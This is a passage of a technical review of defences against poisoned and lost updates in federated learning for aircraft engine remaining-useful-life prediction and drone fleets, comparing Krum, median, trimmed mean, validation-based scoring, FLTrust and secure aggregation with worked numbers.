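A model with an error of 84 cycles is useless when the true values run from 0 to 125. The error was also nearly the same for all five seeds, so the model had probably stopped responding to the sensor data and predicted the same value for every engine.

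Because the four clients have roughly equal weight, a simple mean approximates the attacks' effect on FedAvg. Suppose all four clients would send the same honest update, $\delta$. If one sends $-10\delta$ instead, the mean is $(3\delta - 10\delta)/4 = -1.75\delta$, and the model moves away from a good solution faster than it would have approached it. With $-2\delta$ the mean is $+0.25\delta$, so training should be slow but still go in the right direction. FedAvg's error nevertheless reached 73.6, probably because real updates differ. Where the honest ones partly cancel, a doubled false update can outweigh them.

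In the label-flipping attack, client 3 reversed only its labels for imminent failure and left its RUL values unchanged, but the RUL error still rose by 12 cycles under FedAvg. The failure prediction and the RUL estimate share 29,888 of the network's 30,018 parameters, so false failure labels also damage the part of the model that estimates RUL.

The median and the trimmed mean share a column because they are the same rule with four clients. For each parameter, the trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the middle two, which also gives the median of four numbers. Mitra and colleagues point this out. Their four-client experiment therefore compares three rules, and the matching failures of the median and trimmed mean count as one result.

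The median fails when two of the four clients are attackers. If the honest value of a parameter's change is 1 and both attackers send −10, the server receives −10, −10, 1 and 1. The median of these values is −4.5, the same as the plain mean.

### Why Krum survived two attackers

With four clients and $f=1$, a client's Krum score is the squared distance from its update to the nearest other update. The two attackers each trained honestly, then multiplied their own result by −10. The squared distance between their false updates was therefore

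$$\lVert (-10\,\delta_3) - (-10\,\delta_4) \rVert^2 = 100\,\lVert \delta_3 - \delta_4 \rVert^2$$

Enlarging the attackers' updates pushed them farther apart, and reversing them put them far from the honest clients' updates. For Krum to select an attacker's update, the attackers' original updates would have had to be less than a tenth as far apart as those of clients 1 and 2. That was unlikely, because clients 1 and 2 had the same kind of engines and probably sent fairly similar updates. A test with one attacker from each kind of fleet would have been somewhat harder for Krum, because the two honest clients' updates would have differed more.

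Krum did equally well against multiplication by −2 and by −10 because both put the false update too far from the honest ones. Krum compares the distances between updates, which depend on their size. If the honest updates have length 1 and lie about 0.5 apart, a false update of $-2\delta$ is about 3 away from them and one of $-10\delta$ is about 11 away. Mitra and colleagues give another explanation, that scaling an update leaves its direction unchanged, so Krum ranks the clients in the same order. But a negative factor reverses the direction, and Krum doesn't compare directions.

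Krum's sensitivity to size matters for security because it makes a smaller false update more likely to be selected. A small update can be enough, since the update Krum selects becomes the whole step. Under averaging, an attacker has to enlarge its update to make up for its small share of the total. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018) exploited this in a federation of ten clients with one attacker. The attacker designed its update to serve its own aim while still fitting the training data, and enlarged it only twofold. Krum selected it in 26 of 40 rounds, although ten clients are twice as many as Krum's guarantee requires for one attacker.

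### Two identical false updates

The test with two attackers is called "coordinated", but the attackers agreed only to attack. If they had also agreed to send the same false update, both would have scored zero and the server would have used that update, however extreme it was. Mitra and colleagues did not test this case.

With this many clients, the modified Krum score adds a second neighbour, but that would not help here. Each false update's score would be the squared distance to the nearest honest update. That honest update's score would include the same squared distance plus another, so it would always be higher. No rule could guarantee protection anyway when half of the clients are Byzantine. Krum's error of 24.0 shows that it can withstand two attackers who work separately, which is much easier than withstanding two who collude.

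Sending identical updates is a known attack. *Mitigating Sybil Attacks on Differential Privacy based Federated Learning* (2020) describes a Sybil version, in which one attacker operates several clients and has them all send the same update, so that the distance between the copies is zero and Krum selects one. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) adds a second step. If Krum still doesn't select a copy, the attackers move their common update towards the honest average until it does.

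How likely this is in aviation depends on who controls the clients. Two rival suppliers with different motives for attacking would have no reason to share a file of 30,018 numbers before each round. A company with two subsidiaries in the federation could do it easily, as could an intruder who had broken into two airlines. A federation that uses Krum should therefore check whether any two members are under common control.

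Identical updates can also arise by accident. If two of four clients lose their connection in the same round and the server enters zeros for both, Krum selects one of these identical updates, and the model does not change that round.

In a larger federation of six clients with $f=2$, each Krum score covers an update's two nearest neighbours. A duplicate's score must then include its distance to at least one honest update, so Krum no longer selects a pair of duplicates that lies far from the honest updates. If the honest updates are all a distance $D$ apart, Krum still selects the duplicates when they lie less than about $1.4D$ from the nearest honest update.

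*Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) describes another remedy, FoolsGold, which gives a low weight to updates that point in nearly the same direction. It would catch exact duplicates. But two honest airlines with the same engines and routes may also send similar updates, and FoolsGold could wrongly reduce their influence.

### The price of Krum when every client is honest

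Without any attack, Krum's error was 18.7 cycles, compared with 16.6 for FedAvg, an increase of 12 per cent. The median barely increased the error. Krum's result was also worse than the 17.9 that clients averaged by training alone, so an operator might reasonably question the benefit of joining. This comparison is rough because the federated clients made 100 passes over their data while those training alone made 50, and because a single FedAvg run with honest clients in another part of the study had an error of 17.95, well above the five-seed average.

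Krum loses accuracy because it uses one client's update and discards the other three. With four clients the choice is also partly arbitrary, because the two clients whose updates are closest together always tie for the lowest score. If the software breaks the tie by taking the first client on the list, one operator's data can train the model for many rounds while the other operator in the pair contributes nothing.

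Krum's error was 23.81 ± 10.01 (mean ± standard deviation) under label flipping and under both multiplier attacks. Mitra and colleagues explain that, for a given seed, Krum kept selecting the same client whatever the attacker sent. The false updates almost certainly never entered the model, because three different attacks would otherwise have produced different models.

Yet the error still rose from 18.7 to 23.8, probably because of lost data. Once client 3 stops sending honest updates, client 4 no longer has a neighbour with the same kinds of fault, so its own honest update looks isolated and gets a high score. One attacker thus removes both fleets with fan faults from the training, even though only one of them is malicious. This would also explain why a second attacker raised the error only from 23.8 to 24.0, since client 4 already had little influence.

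In the single-attacker tests, one seed raised Krum's average error. Four of the five runs ended with an error near 19 cycles, and the run with that seed ended near 41. Mitra and colleagues attribute the bad run to Krum selecting an honest client whose model fitted the data poorly. They suggest that Krum sometimes picked a false update in the two-attacker test, but the mean and spread are so similar to those with one attacker that the same unlucky seed is a more natural explanation. An airline would have only one run, and it could not tell from the updates whether that run was the bad one.

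With spreads this large, the difference between Krum's 23.8 and the median's 25.8 under multiplication by −10 means very little, but the gap between 24.0 and 84.0 is meaningful.

### Six clients and harder data

The researchers repeated the tests with six clients, three for each subset. They also ran the four-client version on FD002 and FD004, whose engines fly under six operating conditions. The mean errors, in cycles, were:

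| Setting and attack | FedAvg | Trimmed mean | Median | Krum ($f=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six clients: none | 16.5 | 16.7 | 16.4 | 18.4 |
| Six clients: labels reversed | 18.6 | 17.7 | 17.6 | 19.2 |
| Six clients: one × −2 | 36.4 | 19.4 | 18.7 | 19.2 |
| Six clients: one × −10 | 84.0 | 19.5 | 18.6 | 19.2 |
| Six clients: two × −10 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 37.3 | 20.6 |
| Harder data: none | 20.3 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 23.6 |
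| Harder data: labels reversed | 28.1 | 22.6 | 22.6 | 31.5 |
| Harder data: one × −2 | 44.4 | 31.1 | 31.1 | 31.5 |
| Harder data: one × −10 | 87.1 | 30.1 | 30.1 | 31.5 |
| Harder data: two × −10 | 87.1 | 87.1 | 87.1 | 31.6 |

Against a single attacker, increasing the number of clients from four to six helped more than the choice between median and Krum. When one client multiplied its update by −10, both rules had errors above 23 cycles with four clients and below 20 cycles with six. Six clients with one attacker is also the only attack setting in the study that meets Krum's requirement of $n \geq 2f+3$, where $n$ is the number of clients and $f$ is the number of attackers. With two attackers, Krum requires at least seven clients.

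Krum again did best against two attackers. Its error was 20.8 with $f=2$, the actual number of attackers, and almost the same with $f=1$. The median became less accurate but still worked, since four of the six values for each parameter came from honest participants.

The trimmed mean failed in that test because of its setting. Mitra and colleagues had it drop a quarter of the values at each end, rounded down. A quarter of six is 1.5, so it dropped only one value at each end, and one of the two attackers' false values stayed in the average. If it had dropped two at each end, it would have averaged the middle two values, which gives the median. Mitra and colleagues reran Krum with the right $f$ but did not rerun the trimmed mean with a corrected setting, so the 84.0 is weak evidence of how a properly set trimmed mean would perform.

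On the harder data, Krum was worse than no defence against label flipping, with an error of 31.5 compared with 28.1 for FedAvg and 22.6 for the median. It also did slightly worse than FedAvg in the six-client version of this test. False labels produce an update of ordinary size, which does limited harm when averaged with the others, whereas Krum discards most of the honest updates to exclude it. The same would apply if an airline mislabelled its engines by mistake. When all clients were honest, Krum increased the error by 1.9 cycles in the six-client federation and by 3.3 on the harder data.

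An operator that mainly fears one bad client would do better with the median, judging by these errors. Krum makes more sense if two clients might attack at once but are unlikely to be working together.

### Reporting the best of fifty rounds

For all these figures, Mitra and colleagues used the round of each run with the lowest NASA score, a measure that penalizes overestimates of RUL more than underestimates. Predicting 30 cycles too many adds about 19 points, and 30 too few adds about 9. They calculated the score on the same 200 test engines they used to report the error.

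An airline could not pick its model this way, because it does not know the true remaining useful life of its engines. It would have to stop after a fixed number of rounds or set aside some engines with known failures, and such engines are scarce. The reported errors are therefore somewhat optimistic. The researchers acknowledge that each figure is a best case, but argue that the comparison between rules is still fair because they treated every rule the same way.

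That argument is not fully convincing. A rule whose error varies from round to round gains more from choosing the best of fifty than a steady one does, and Krum's error may vary more because the server can switch from one client's update to another's. Damage that builds up slowly can also be missing from the results if an early round scores best. But FedAvg does badly even in its best round. Under the tenfold attack, none of the fifty rounds produced a model with a better NASA score than the one whose error was 84.0.

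### Other attack studies on the same engines

Mitra and colleagues also describe the attacks in the two other C-MAPSS studies from 2026. In the study by Tallat and colleagues, 20 per cent of the clients used gradient ascent, which trains the model to make larger errors and is similar to sending a reversed update. In Li's study, the attackers enlarged their updates.

The size limit in Li's defence is well suited to that attack. In the four-client example, it would cut $-10\delta$ to about $-\delta$, making the mean of the four updates $+0.5\delta$, so the model would improve slowly instead of collapsing. The limit would do nothing against reversed labels, since those updates already have a normal size. Both studies report good results against the attacks they chose, but neither defence has been tested against the other attacks in Mitra and colleagues' set.

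*TrustFed*, a system from 2021, may be an earlier study. Mitra and colleagues' survey lists it as a C-MAPSS study of free-riding, in which clients take the shared model without contributing to it. Its own abstract describes a defence against model poisoning that uses statistical outlier detection to find attackers and remove them from training, and a blockchain to record each participant's reputation. This record carries information between rounds, which Krum and the median do not use. It could help expose a client that repeatedly sends suspicious updates, but it could equally penalise an honest airline whose engines are unlike everyone else's.

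## Faulty sensors and models checked by other airlines

Krum and the median assess an update by comparing it with the others. This comparison can miss an update based on data from a broken temperature probe, and it may discount one from an honest airline with unusual engines. In another group of defences, the server or the other clients test how well each client's model predicts, and the better models get more influence. These tests require someone to supply records of engines that ran to failure.

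### How airlines score one another's models

Landau and colleagues leave these records with the airlines. Each airline sets aside 20 per cent of its flights as private validation data and trains on the rest. A round then runs as follows:

1. Each airline trains the shared model for one pass over its training flights and sends the resulting model to the server.
2. The server forwards every model to all the airlines.
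3. Each airline runs the models on its own validation flights and returns only the loss, here the RMSE.
4. The server takes the median of the losses for a model as that model's score. Lower is better.
5. The server combines the models according to their scores.

With six airlines, this means 36 tests per round. Another version needs only six: the server sends each model to one randomly chosen airline and uses the loss measured there as the model's score. Testing updates on other clients' data is an older idea, and *Federated Learning with Unreliable Clients* (2021) lists it among existing defences.

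For the last step, Landau and colleagues tried two methods. One takes the model with the best score and discards the rest, much as Krum does with updates. The other, softmax, is a weighted average. If $E_i$ is the score of airline $i$'s model, its weight $\alpha_i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{1}{E_i}, \qquad Z_i = \frac{A_i - \bar A}{\sigma}, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{Z_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z_j}}$$

where $\bar A$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $A_i$.

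Suppose two airlines' models score 20 and 25. The inverses are 0.05 and 0.04, with a mean of 0.045 and a standard deviation of about 0.0071, so the $Z$ values are +0.707 and −0.707. Their exponentials are 2.03 and 0.49, which gives weights of 0.80 and 0.20. If the server skipped the $Z$ values and exponentiated the inverses directly, the weights would be 0.5025 and 0.4975, and the better model would have almost no advantage.

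However, the middle step can give airlines with almost equally good models very unequal influence. With two airlines, the $Z$ values are always ±0.707 unless the scores are equal, so scores of 20 and 20.1 also lead to weights of 0.80 and 0.20. In a larger federation, multiplying all the gaps between the inverses by ten leaves the weights unchanged.

A useless model also keeps some weight. If five of six airlines score equally well and the sixth scores very badly, it still gets about 1.7 per cent of the weight. This does little harm if the sixth airline's sensors are just noisy, but an attacker could multiply the model's parameters by a million and ruin the average. Softmax therefore defends against bad data, but not against arbitrary updates unless the server also limits their size.

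### Six airlines, two of them with noisy sensors

To test these rules, Landau and colleagues again used their federation of six airlines with one N-CMAPSS engine each, and added random noise to the sensor readings of two engines. At a noise level of 1.0, the noise varies as much as the sensor's readings did over all the engine's flights. The table shows the RMSE in flights on the three test engines. "Full" means that all the airlines tested each model, and "Random" means that only one did.

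| Aggregation rule | No noise | Noise 0.1 | Noise 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 9.9 | 10.2 | 12.3 |
| Full-Softmax | 10.1 | 12.9 | 10.1 |
| Full-Best | 11.6 | 11.7 | 9.5 |
| Random-Softmax | 11.2 | 12.0 | 10.5 |
| Random-Best | 12.2 | 10.4 | 13.4 |

FedAvg was the most accurate rule with little or no noise. It still did well at a noise level of 0.5 but got worse from 0.7 onwards. A slightly noisy record still contains a good deal of information about how an engine wore out, and the defences lose accuracy by discarding part of it. FedAvg gives the two noisy airlines more than a third of the total weight, which is reasonable at a noise level of 0.1 but harmful at 1.0.

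A federation cannot know beforehand how bad its members' sensors will get. One compromise would be to compute the scores in every round but act on them only when one airline's score is far worse than the others'. Landau and colleagues did not test this.

Random-Best had a higher RMSE than FedAvg under heavy noise because it kept choosing bad models. In 8 of 50 rounds it selected the model of an airline with heavily noisy data. At the lower noise level it selected that airline 17 times, more often than any other. A single loss depends on the validator's engine as well as on the model, so a poor model tested on an easy engine can score better than a good model tested on a hard one. Each such mistake replaces the whole shared model. Random-Best's mean absolute error under heavy noise was lower than FedAvg's, at 9.0 flights compared with 10.2, so some very large errors must account for its high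 RMSE.

The results also differ a lot between test engines. The six airlines' engines all flew long flights, as did test engine 11, but test engine 14's flights lasted only about 34 minutes. Under heavy noise, Full-Softmax had an error of 5.9 flights on engine 11, compared with 13.8 for FedAvg, but on engine 14 its error was 13.7, compared with 11.9 for FedAvg. Under light noise, its error was again lower than FedAvg's on engine 11 (5.2 compared with 8.8) and much higher on engine 14 (18.9 compared with 12.8). This is probably because the airlines' validation flights were all long, so models that do well on long flights scored higher. Checks by other airlines can only measure how well a model performs on the kinds of flights those airlines fly.

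The study uses only three test engines and doesn't report the spread over repeated runs. Landau and colleagues attribute Full-Softmax's better result at the higher noise level to heavy noise being easier to detect. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why a little noise raised the error from 10.1 to 12.9, and chance may have played a part. FedAvg's decline under heavy noise is better supported than the ranking of the four alternatives.

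### False losses and exposed models

The airlines in this test had bad sensors, but none of them lied. A malicious airline could falsify the losses it reports as well as its model, and the median gives only partial protection. Suppose two of six airlines collude. The four honest airlines measure losses of 8, 10, 16 and 20 for an honest model, and 12, 14, 18 and 24 for the attackers' model, which is worse at every rank. The attackers report 1,000 for the honest model and 0 for their own. The median of six numbers is the mean of the middle two, so the honest model scores 18 and the attackers' model wins with a lower score of 13.

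This works because honest losses vary widely between airlines with different engines and routes, and false reports from a minority can move a score within that range but not beyond it. That limit disappears once half the validators are dishonest or have noisy data. With three dishonest validators out of six, for example, one of the two middle numbers is false. In the random version, a single dishonest validator decides the score of whichever model it receives.

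Landau and colleagues also use the validation data to choose the best round of training. This is valuable because regulators expect validated models and airlines have no test engines to spare. To compare rounds, the server adds up the airlines' losses on the shared model instead of taking the median, so one airline could make it reject any round by reporting an enormous loss.

Privacy is the other difficulty, because every competitor receives a copy of an airline's model and, as Landau and colleagues acknowledge, could use it to infer characteristics of the training data. The server withholds the airline's name, but with six airlines and distinctive fleets, the name may not be hard to guess.

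*FLShield* (Kabir, Song and colleagues, 2023) aims to protect clients' training data from validators and to catch validators that lie. The server blends each client's update with similar ones before sending it to the validators, and in the paper's tests an attacker could not reconstruct recognisable training images from the blends. The client's own update must still be the largest part of the blend, or the test would reveal little about that client. Validators report the change in loss separately for each class of data, which makes honest reports agree more closely, so the server can filter out reports that differ from the rest. Remaining useful life has no classes, so an engine federation would have to divide it into bands, and few airlines have enough failures to fill every band.

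### A small trusted dataset at the server

The server could avoid dishonest validators by testing the updates itself. It would need some trustworthy data, but possibly not much. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, gave their server 100 images of handwritten digits. It computed the shared model with and without each update, compared the losses on those images, and discarded the updates that increased the loss most.

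In tests with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, the check reduced the error rate under an attack designed for the trimmed mean from 23 per cent to 12, the same as without an attack. It was much less useful with Krum, where an attack designed for that rule still caused an error rate of 58 per cent, compared with 14 without an attack. This is probably because the attackers send similar updates, so if the server leaves one out, Krum selects another and the loss hardly changes.

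Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, score each update separately, which avoids this problem. In the notation used here, the score of update $\delta_k$ is

$$s_k = L(w_t) - L(w_t + \delta_k) - \rho\,\lVert \delta_k \rVert^2$$

where $L$ is the loss on a few of the server's samples. The difference between the two losses measures how much the update improves the model, and the last term penalises large updates. The server draws new samples after the updates arrive, so an attacker cannot tailor its update to them. It then averages the updates with the highest scores, leaving out at least as many as there are faulty clients.

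Zeno needs only one honest client, rather than an honest majority, because the server has its own data. However, Xie and colleagues' proof assumes that the server's samples represent the clients' combined data without bias.

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, use the trusted data to train instead of to test. In each round the server computes its own update, $\delta_0$, and gives each client a trust score that depends on the angle between the two updates:

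$$T_k = \max\bigl(0,\ \cos(\delta_k, \delta_0)\bigr), \qquad F = \frac{1}{\sum_j T_j}\sum_k T_k\,\frac{\lVert\delta_0\rVert}{\lVert\delta_k\rVert}\,\delta_k$$

The server rescales every update to the length of its own, so an attacker gains nothing by sending a longer one. In the earlier example with five clients, suppose the server's own update is (1.0, 1.9). The four honest updates get trust scores above 0.99. The false update, (−10, −20), points almost exactly the opposite way and gets a score of zero. Even if four of the five clients sent it, the server would still use only the honest client's update.

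With 100 trusted examples, FLTrust's error rates under untargeted attacks were at most four percentage points higher than FedAvg's without an attack. FLTrust also withstood attacks designed against it when 40 to 60 per cent of the clients were malicious, depending on the dataset. The clients' data were still essential, because on one version of MNIST a model trained only on the server's examples had an error rate of 21 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for FLTrust.

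The server's trusted examples have to resemble the clients' data. On the same version of MNIST, when 40 per cent of the trusted examples showed the same digit, the error rate under attack was at most 8 per cent. When 80 per cent did, the tailored attack raised the error rate to 90 per cent.

The need for a trusted dataset is a serious obstacle for airlines. Cao and colleagues suggest that a company could pay people to label a hundred digits, but nobody can label an engine's remaining useful life by looking at its sensor readings. The label exists only for the few engines that ran to failure. Landau and colleagues reject a trusted dataset because the airlines would have to give the server some of their data, which they joined a federation to avoid.

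Public simulator data might fill the gap, but they could differ from a real fleet's data in ways that make FLTrust fail. If the server's data covered only compressor faults, for example, an honest airline whose engines have fan faults might get a low trust score. An engine manufacturer with failure records from many operators would be a better source, if the airlines trusted it to choose the examples.

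Recent methods still need such data. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) requires only one honest client per round but relies on a trusted server that can evaluate every update. *FedGuard* (2025) uses a public dataset to simulate honest and malicious clients and trains a detector to tell them apart.

### Hiding updates while checking them

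All these defences require someone to examine individual updates or the models they produce. Secure aggregation is designed to prevent this, because an update can reveal the data behind it. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (2026) describes the original method, in which each pair of clients agrees on a random number. One client adds the number to its update and the other subtracts it, so the numbers cancel when the updates are summed.

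Suppose three airlines want to send +0.10, +0.20 and −0.10. The first two share the number 7, the first and third share −3, and the last two share 4. They send:

- Airline 1: 0.10 + 7 − 3 = 4.10
- Airline 2: 0.20 − 7 + 4 = −2.80
- Airline 3: −0.10 + 3 − 4 = −1.10

The server adds these and gets 0.20, the correct total, without learning any airline's contribution. But if the third airline masks −10 instead of −0.10, the server receives −11.00 from it. Real masks come from such a large range that this number would look no more suspicious than the others. The server gets a total of −9.70 and cannot tell which airline spoiled it.

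*CQSA* (2026) notes that secure aggregation can prevent the server from seeing individual updates. *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) describes the same conflict between hiding each client's contribution for privacy and comparing contributions for security. Most earlier surveys treated privacy and security separately, according to *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025).

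One compromise is to add up the updates in small groups and compare the totals. Xia, Hofmeister and colleagues (2025), in *Perfect Privacy for Discriminator-Based Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning*, object that the totals still leak information. In a small federation, the groups would also be tiny. If six airlines formed three pairs, rejecting an attacker's pair would also exclude the honest airline in it.

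Xia and colleagues instead run a version of FLTrust on hidden updates. Each client splits its update into coded pieces, called secret shares, and gives one to every client. A few shares reveal nothing about the update, but the clients can still add and multiply them. They send the results to the server, which recovers only the final average. It is difficult to test whether a trust score is negative using shares, so Xia and colleagues replace that test with a cubic polynomial, which needs only addition and multiplication.

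The cost is a larger federation or an outside helper. Let $f$ clients be Byzantine, let $t$ clients pool what they see to learn about the others, and let $e$ drop out. In the simplest configuration, the scheme requires

$$n \geq 2f + 5t + e + 1$$

clients, or eight when $f = t = 1$ and nobody drops out. If a trusted third party hands out random numbers before training starts, the requirement falls to $n \geq f + t + e + 1$, or three clients in the same case. That is feasible for airlines. The server still needs a clean, representative dataset, though, so the scheme protects the airlines' updates without solving the shortage of trusted failure records.

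The private version was about as accurate as FLTrust under most of the attacks Xia and colleagues tried. Both did badly against an attack called "a little is enough", which hides small harmful changes within the normal variation of honest updates. When a quarter of the clients were malicious, the attack reduced accuracy on a set of clothing images from 89 per cent to 66 per cent under FLTrust and to 33 per cent under the private version.

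Another option is to divide the work between two servers, as in *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression* (2025). The updates stay private if both servers follow the protocol and an attacker sees the data of only one. The airlines would need two operators they trust not to collude.

*SLVR* (Choi, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to supplying what Landau and colleagues' scheme lacks. It also scores each client's model on other clients' private data, but a committee of computers does the calculation on secret shares, so competitors never receive the model. The server needs no data of its own. Under attacks tailored to each defence, SLVR outperformed earlier methods by up to 50 per cent on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

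More than half of the committee must be honest, so a committee of three can tolerate one corrupt member. That member may still be able to halt the calculation by breaking the protocol, but it cannot make the server accept a wrong total. Secret sharing does not stop an airline from supplying false validation data. Choi and colleagues allow for this, but they assume a large federation in which only about 10 per cent of the clients are corrupt. In a federation of six airlines, one corrupt member is 17 per cent.

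## Lost links, jamming and stolen identities

The defences described so far assume that the server receives a complete update from every client and knows who sent it, but radio links to drones guarantee neither. *Towards Reliable Participation in UAV-Enabled Federated Edge Learning on Non-IID Data* (Cheriguene, Jaafar and colleagues, 2023) lists ordinary reasons why a drone's update may never arrive: the drone flies out of range, runs out of battery or loses its connection. The server must then repeat the round or build a possibly biased model from the updates it has. An attacker can cause the same losses by jamming the link with radio noise.

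### What a bad channel does to an update

A bad channel can lose an update, delay it, corrupt some of its numbers or let an attacker replace it.

Even a low rate of packet loss matters, because each update fills many packets. At four bytes per parameter, an engine model with 30,018 parameters is about 120 kilobytes, or 86 packets of 1,400 bytes. If the link drops one packet in a hundred at random and the sender doesn't resend the missing ones, only 42 per cent of updates arrive whole. Resending them fills the gaps but takes time. *Asynchronous Decentralized Federated Learning over Lossy Wireless Links* (2026) reviews six methods for clients that work at different speeds and notes that all assume lossless delivery.

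If the server fills gaps in an honest update with zeros, the update becomes partly false. The server could instead take the median of the values that arrived for each parameter, but then honest clients would need to have sent most of the values for every parameter.

Even a complete update may point in a direction that was useful several rounds ago if it arrives late, because the client computed it from an old copy of the model. A robust rule may then discard it as an outlier.

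Corruption is easier to deal with. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number calculated from the message. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the message if the results differ. This catches interference, but an attacker who alters the message can attach a new checksum. An authentication code prevents that because calculating it requires a secret key. Both methods turn a corrupted update into a lost one, which is usually better because a single wrong number can ruin an average. If the code also covers the round number, the server can reject an old update that an attacker recorded and sent again.

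Neither method catches a wrong update from a drone with a faulty camera, or from a captured drone that still holds its key.

### How missing updates can give attackers a majority

Robust rules need most of the updates that the server combines to be honest, and an honest majority of registered clients doesn't ensure this. The median can tolerate three malicious drones out of ten. But if four of the honest drones lose their links, the server receives six updates, three of them false, and no rule that uses only the updates can guarantee a useful result.

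If four of the ten links failed at random, all four would belong to honest drones in one case out of six. But attackers know which drones they control, so they can jam only the honest ones. An average loss rate measured in peacetime is therefore a poor guide to the risk under attack.

A server can create the same problem by inviting only some of the clients to each round, a common way to save bandwidth. Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once*, give the formula for the chance of a safe sample. With 20 clients, four of them malicious, and five chosen at random per round, the chance of a malicious majority is

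$$\frac{\binom{4}{3}\binom{16}{2}+\binom{4}{4}\binom{16}{1}}{\binom{20}{5}} = \frac{496}{15{,}504} \approx 3.2\%$$

Over 50 rounds, the chance that this happens at least once is $1 - 0.968^{50}$, or about 80 per cent. Krum's guarantee fails much more often. With five updates, it holds only if at most one is false, and a quarter of the samples contain at least two false updates.

A single round with a malicious majority may be enough to undo a model's training. Malinovsky and colleagues simulated attackers who behave honestly until they have a majority, then send the update that returns the model to its starting point. Five of the 20 clients were malicious and the server sampled four per round, which gives a malicious majority in 3.2 per cent of rounds. Even though the server used a robust aggregation rule, the model never got away from its starting point for long without an extra defence.

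Inviting seven clients instead of five reduces the risk to 0.7 per cent per round, or 30 per cent over 50 rounds. Eight is worse than seven, because four malicious clients out of eight make a tie. With nine, the honest clients always have a majority.

For large fleets, Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, derived a sample size that is sufficient. Let the server invite $n'$ clients and use a rule that tolerates $f'$ false updates, where $f'/n'$ is above $f/n$ but below one half. The sample stays within that limit in all $T$ rounds, with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, if

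$$n' \geq \frac{\ln(T/\epsilon)}{D(f'/n',\, f/n)}, \qquad D(a,b) = a\ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

If a fifth of the fleet is malicious, choosing 35 drones per round is enough for 95 per cent confidence over 50 rounds. This number depends on the malicious share, not the fleet's size, so it is the same for a thousand drones or ten thousand. The calculation assumes that the server chooses at random and that all 35 drones reply, so it no longer holds if a jammer silences some of the honest ones.

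### Rules for clients that come and go

Malinovsky and colleagues limit how much a single round can change the direction of training. The server keeps the previous round's combined update, $F_{t-1}$, and calculates

$$F_t = F_{t-1} + \mathrm{Agg}\bigl\{\mathrm{clip}_{\lambda}(\delta_k - F_{t-1})\bigr\}$$

Here Agg is a robust rule, and clip shortens any difference longer than $\lambda$. The method resembles centred clipping, but $\lambda$ is proportional to how far the model moved in the last round, so $\lambda$ shrinks as training converges.

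Suppose the previous value for one parameter was 0.10 and $\lambda$ is 0.05. Two honest clients send 0.09 and 0.11, and three malicious ones send −10. The ordinary median is −10. With clipping, the differences from the previous value are −0.01 and +0.01 for the honest clients and −0.05 for each malicious one. The median difference is −0.05, so the new value is 0.05, a step half as large in the same direction.

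With clipping, the simulated training recovered from the attack and reached the right solution. The test was easy because the model was simple and every client had the whole dataset. The version with a proof also needs an occasional round with a larger sample of clients, at least nine in the example with 20. The simpler formula above is a heuristic.

The server can also fill the gaps with stored values. In *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2025), it stores each client's latest momentum, the running average of that client's gradients. In every round, the server applies a robust rule to all $n$ entries. It uses fresh entries from the clients that took part and stored entries for the rest, shrinking the stored ones a little each round. If four of the ten drones fell silent, the server would still combine ten entries, only three of them false. The stored entries become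 outdated as the model changes, so this should help more with a brief interruption than with a drone that has crashed.

They tested the method with 25 clients, five of them malicious. In the hardest setting, each client had a 10 per cent chance of taking part in a round, so the server usually received updates from only two or three. FedAvg with centred clipping in place of the mean collapsed during the first pass over the data. The new method was the most accurate in most settings, and a version of Malinovsky and colleagues' clipping was stable but less accurate. However, results were poor with some robust rules, and the proof allows a much smaller share of malicious clients than the experiment had. With the constants the researchers use as an illustration, the limit at this participation rate is about 0.2 per cent, while a single client in 25 is 4 per cent.

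Both methods still work in rounds, so one slow drone can hold up the others. In asynchronous training the server doesn't wait for everyone. Cox, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous Byzantine Federated Learning*, propose a compromise named Catalyst:

1. The server waits for $2f+1$ updates computed from the current model.
2. It groups them by direction, keeps the largest group, shortens any very long updates in it and averages the group.
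3. When a late update arrives, the server repeats the grouping with that update included. If the update passes this check, the server uses it in the next step.

With ten drones and $f=3$, the server needs seven updates and can leave the slowest three for later. If four honest drones dropped out permanently, only six would remain and the server would wait indefinitely. Jamming could therefore stop the training, but it would not give the attackers control of the model, which would be worse. The grouping depends on the honest updates being similar enough to form the largest group. In tests on images and text, Catalyst's accuracy under attack was up to 1.75 times that of earlier asynchronous methods.

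Fully asynchronous training applies each update as soon as it arrives. A limit on the number of malicious clients is then of little use, because a client that sends ten times as many updates has ten times the influence. Otsuka, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling*, call this a flooding attack. Their method, Throttle, gives a client's first update in a round the weight $1/n$, the next $1/q$, then $1/q^2$ and so on. However many updates a client sends, their total weight stays below

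$$\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{q-1}$$

With ten clients and $q = 11$, the limit is 0.2. With $q = 1.1$ it is 10.1, which restricts very little, although the server also clips the length of the repeated updates. The lower value gave the fastest training in a test without attackers, so an operator who wants more protection has to accept slower training.

In the Throttle tests on handwritten digits, five of 25 clients were malicious and sent up to 94 per cent of all updates. Throttle stayed accurate under this flooding, while several older methods became much less accurate. But it was only about 60 per cent accurate against an attack named Empire, in which the malicious clients send a reversed copy of the honest clients' average update. Two older methods that use momentum reached 94 and 96 per cent against the same attack.

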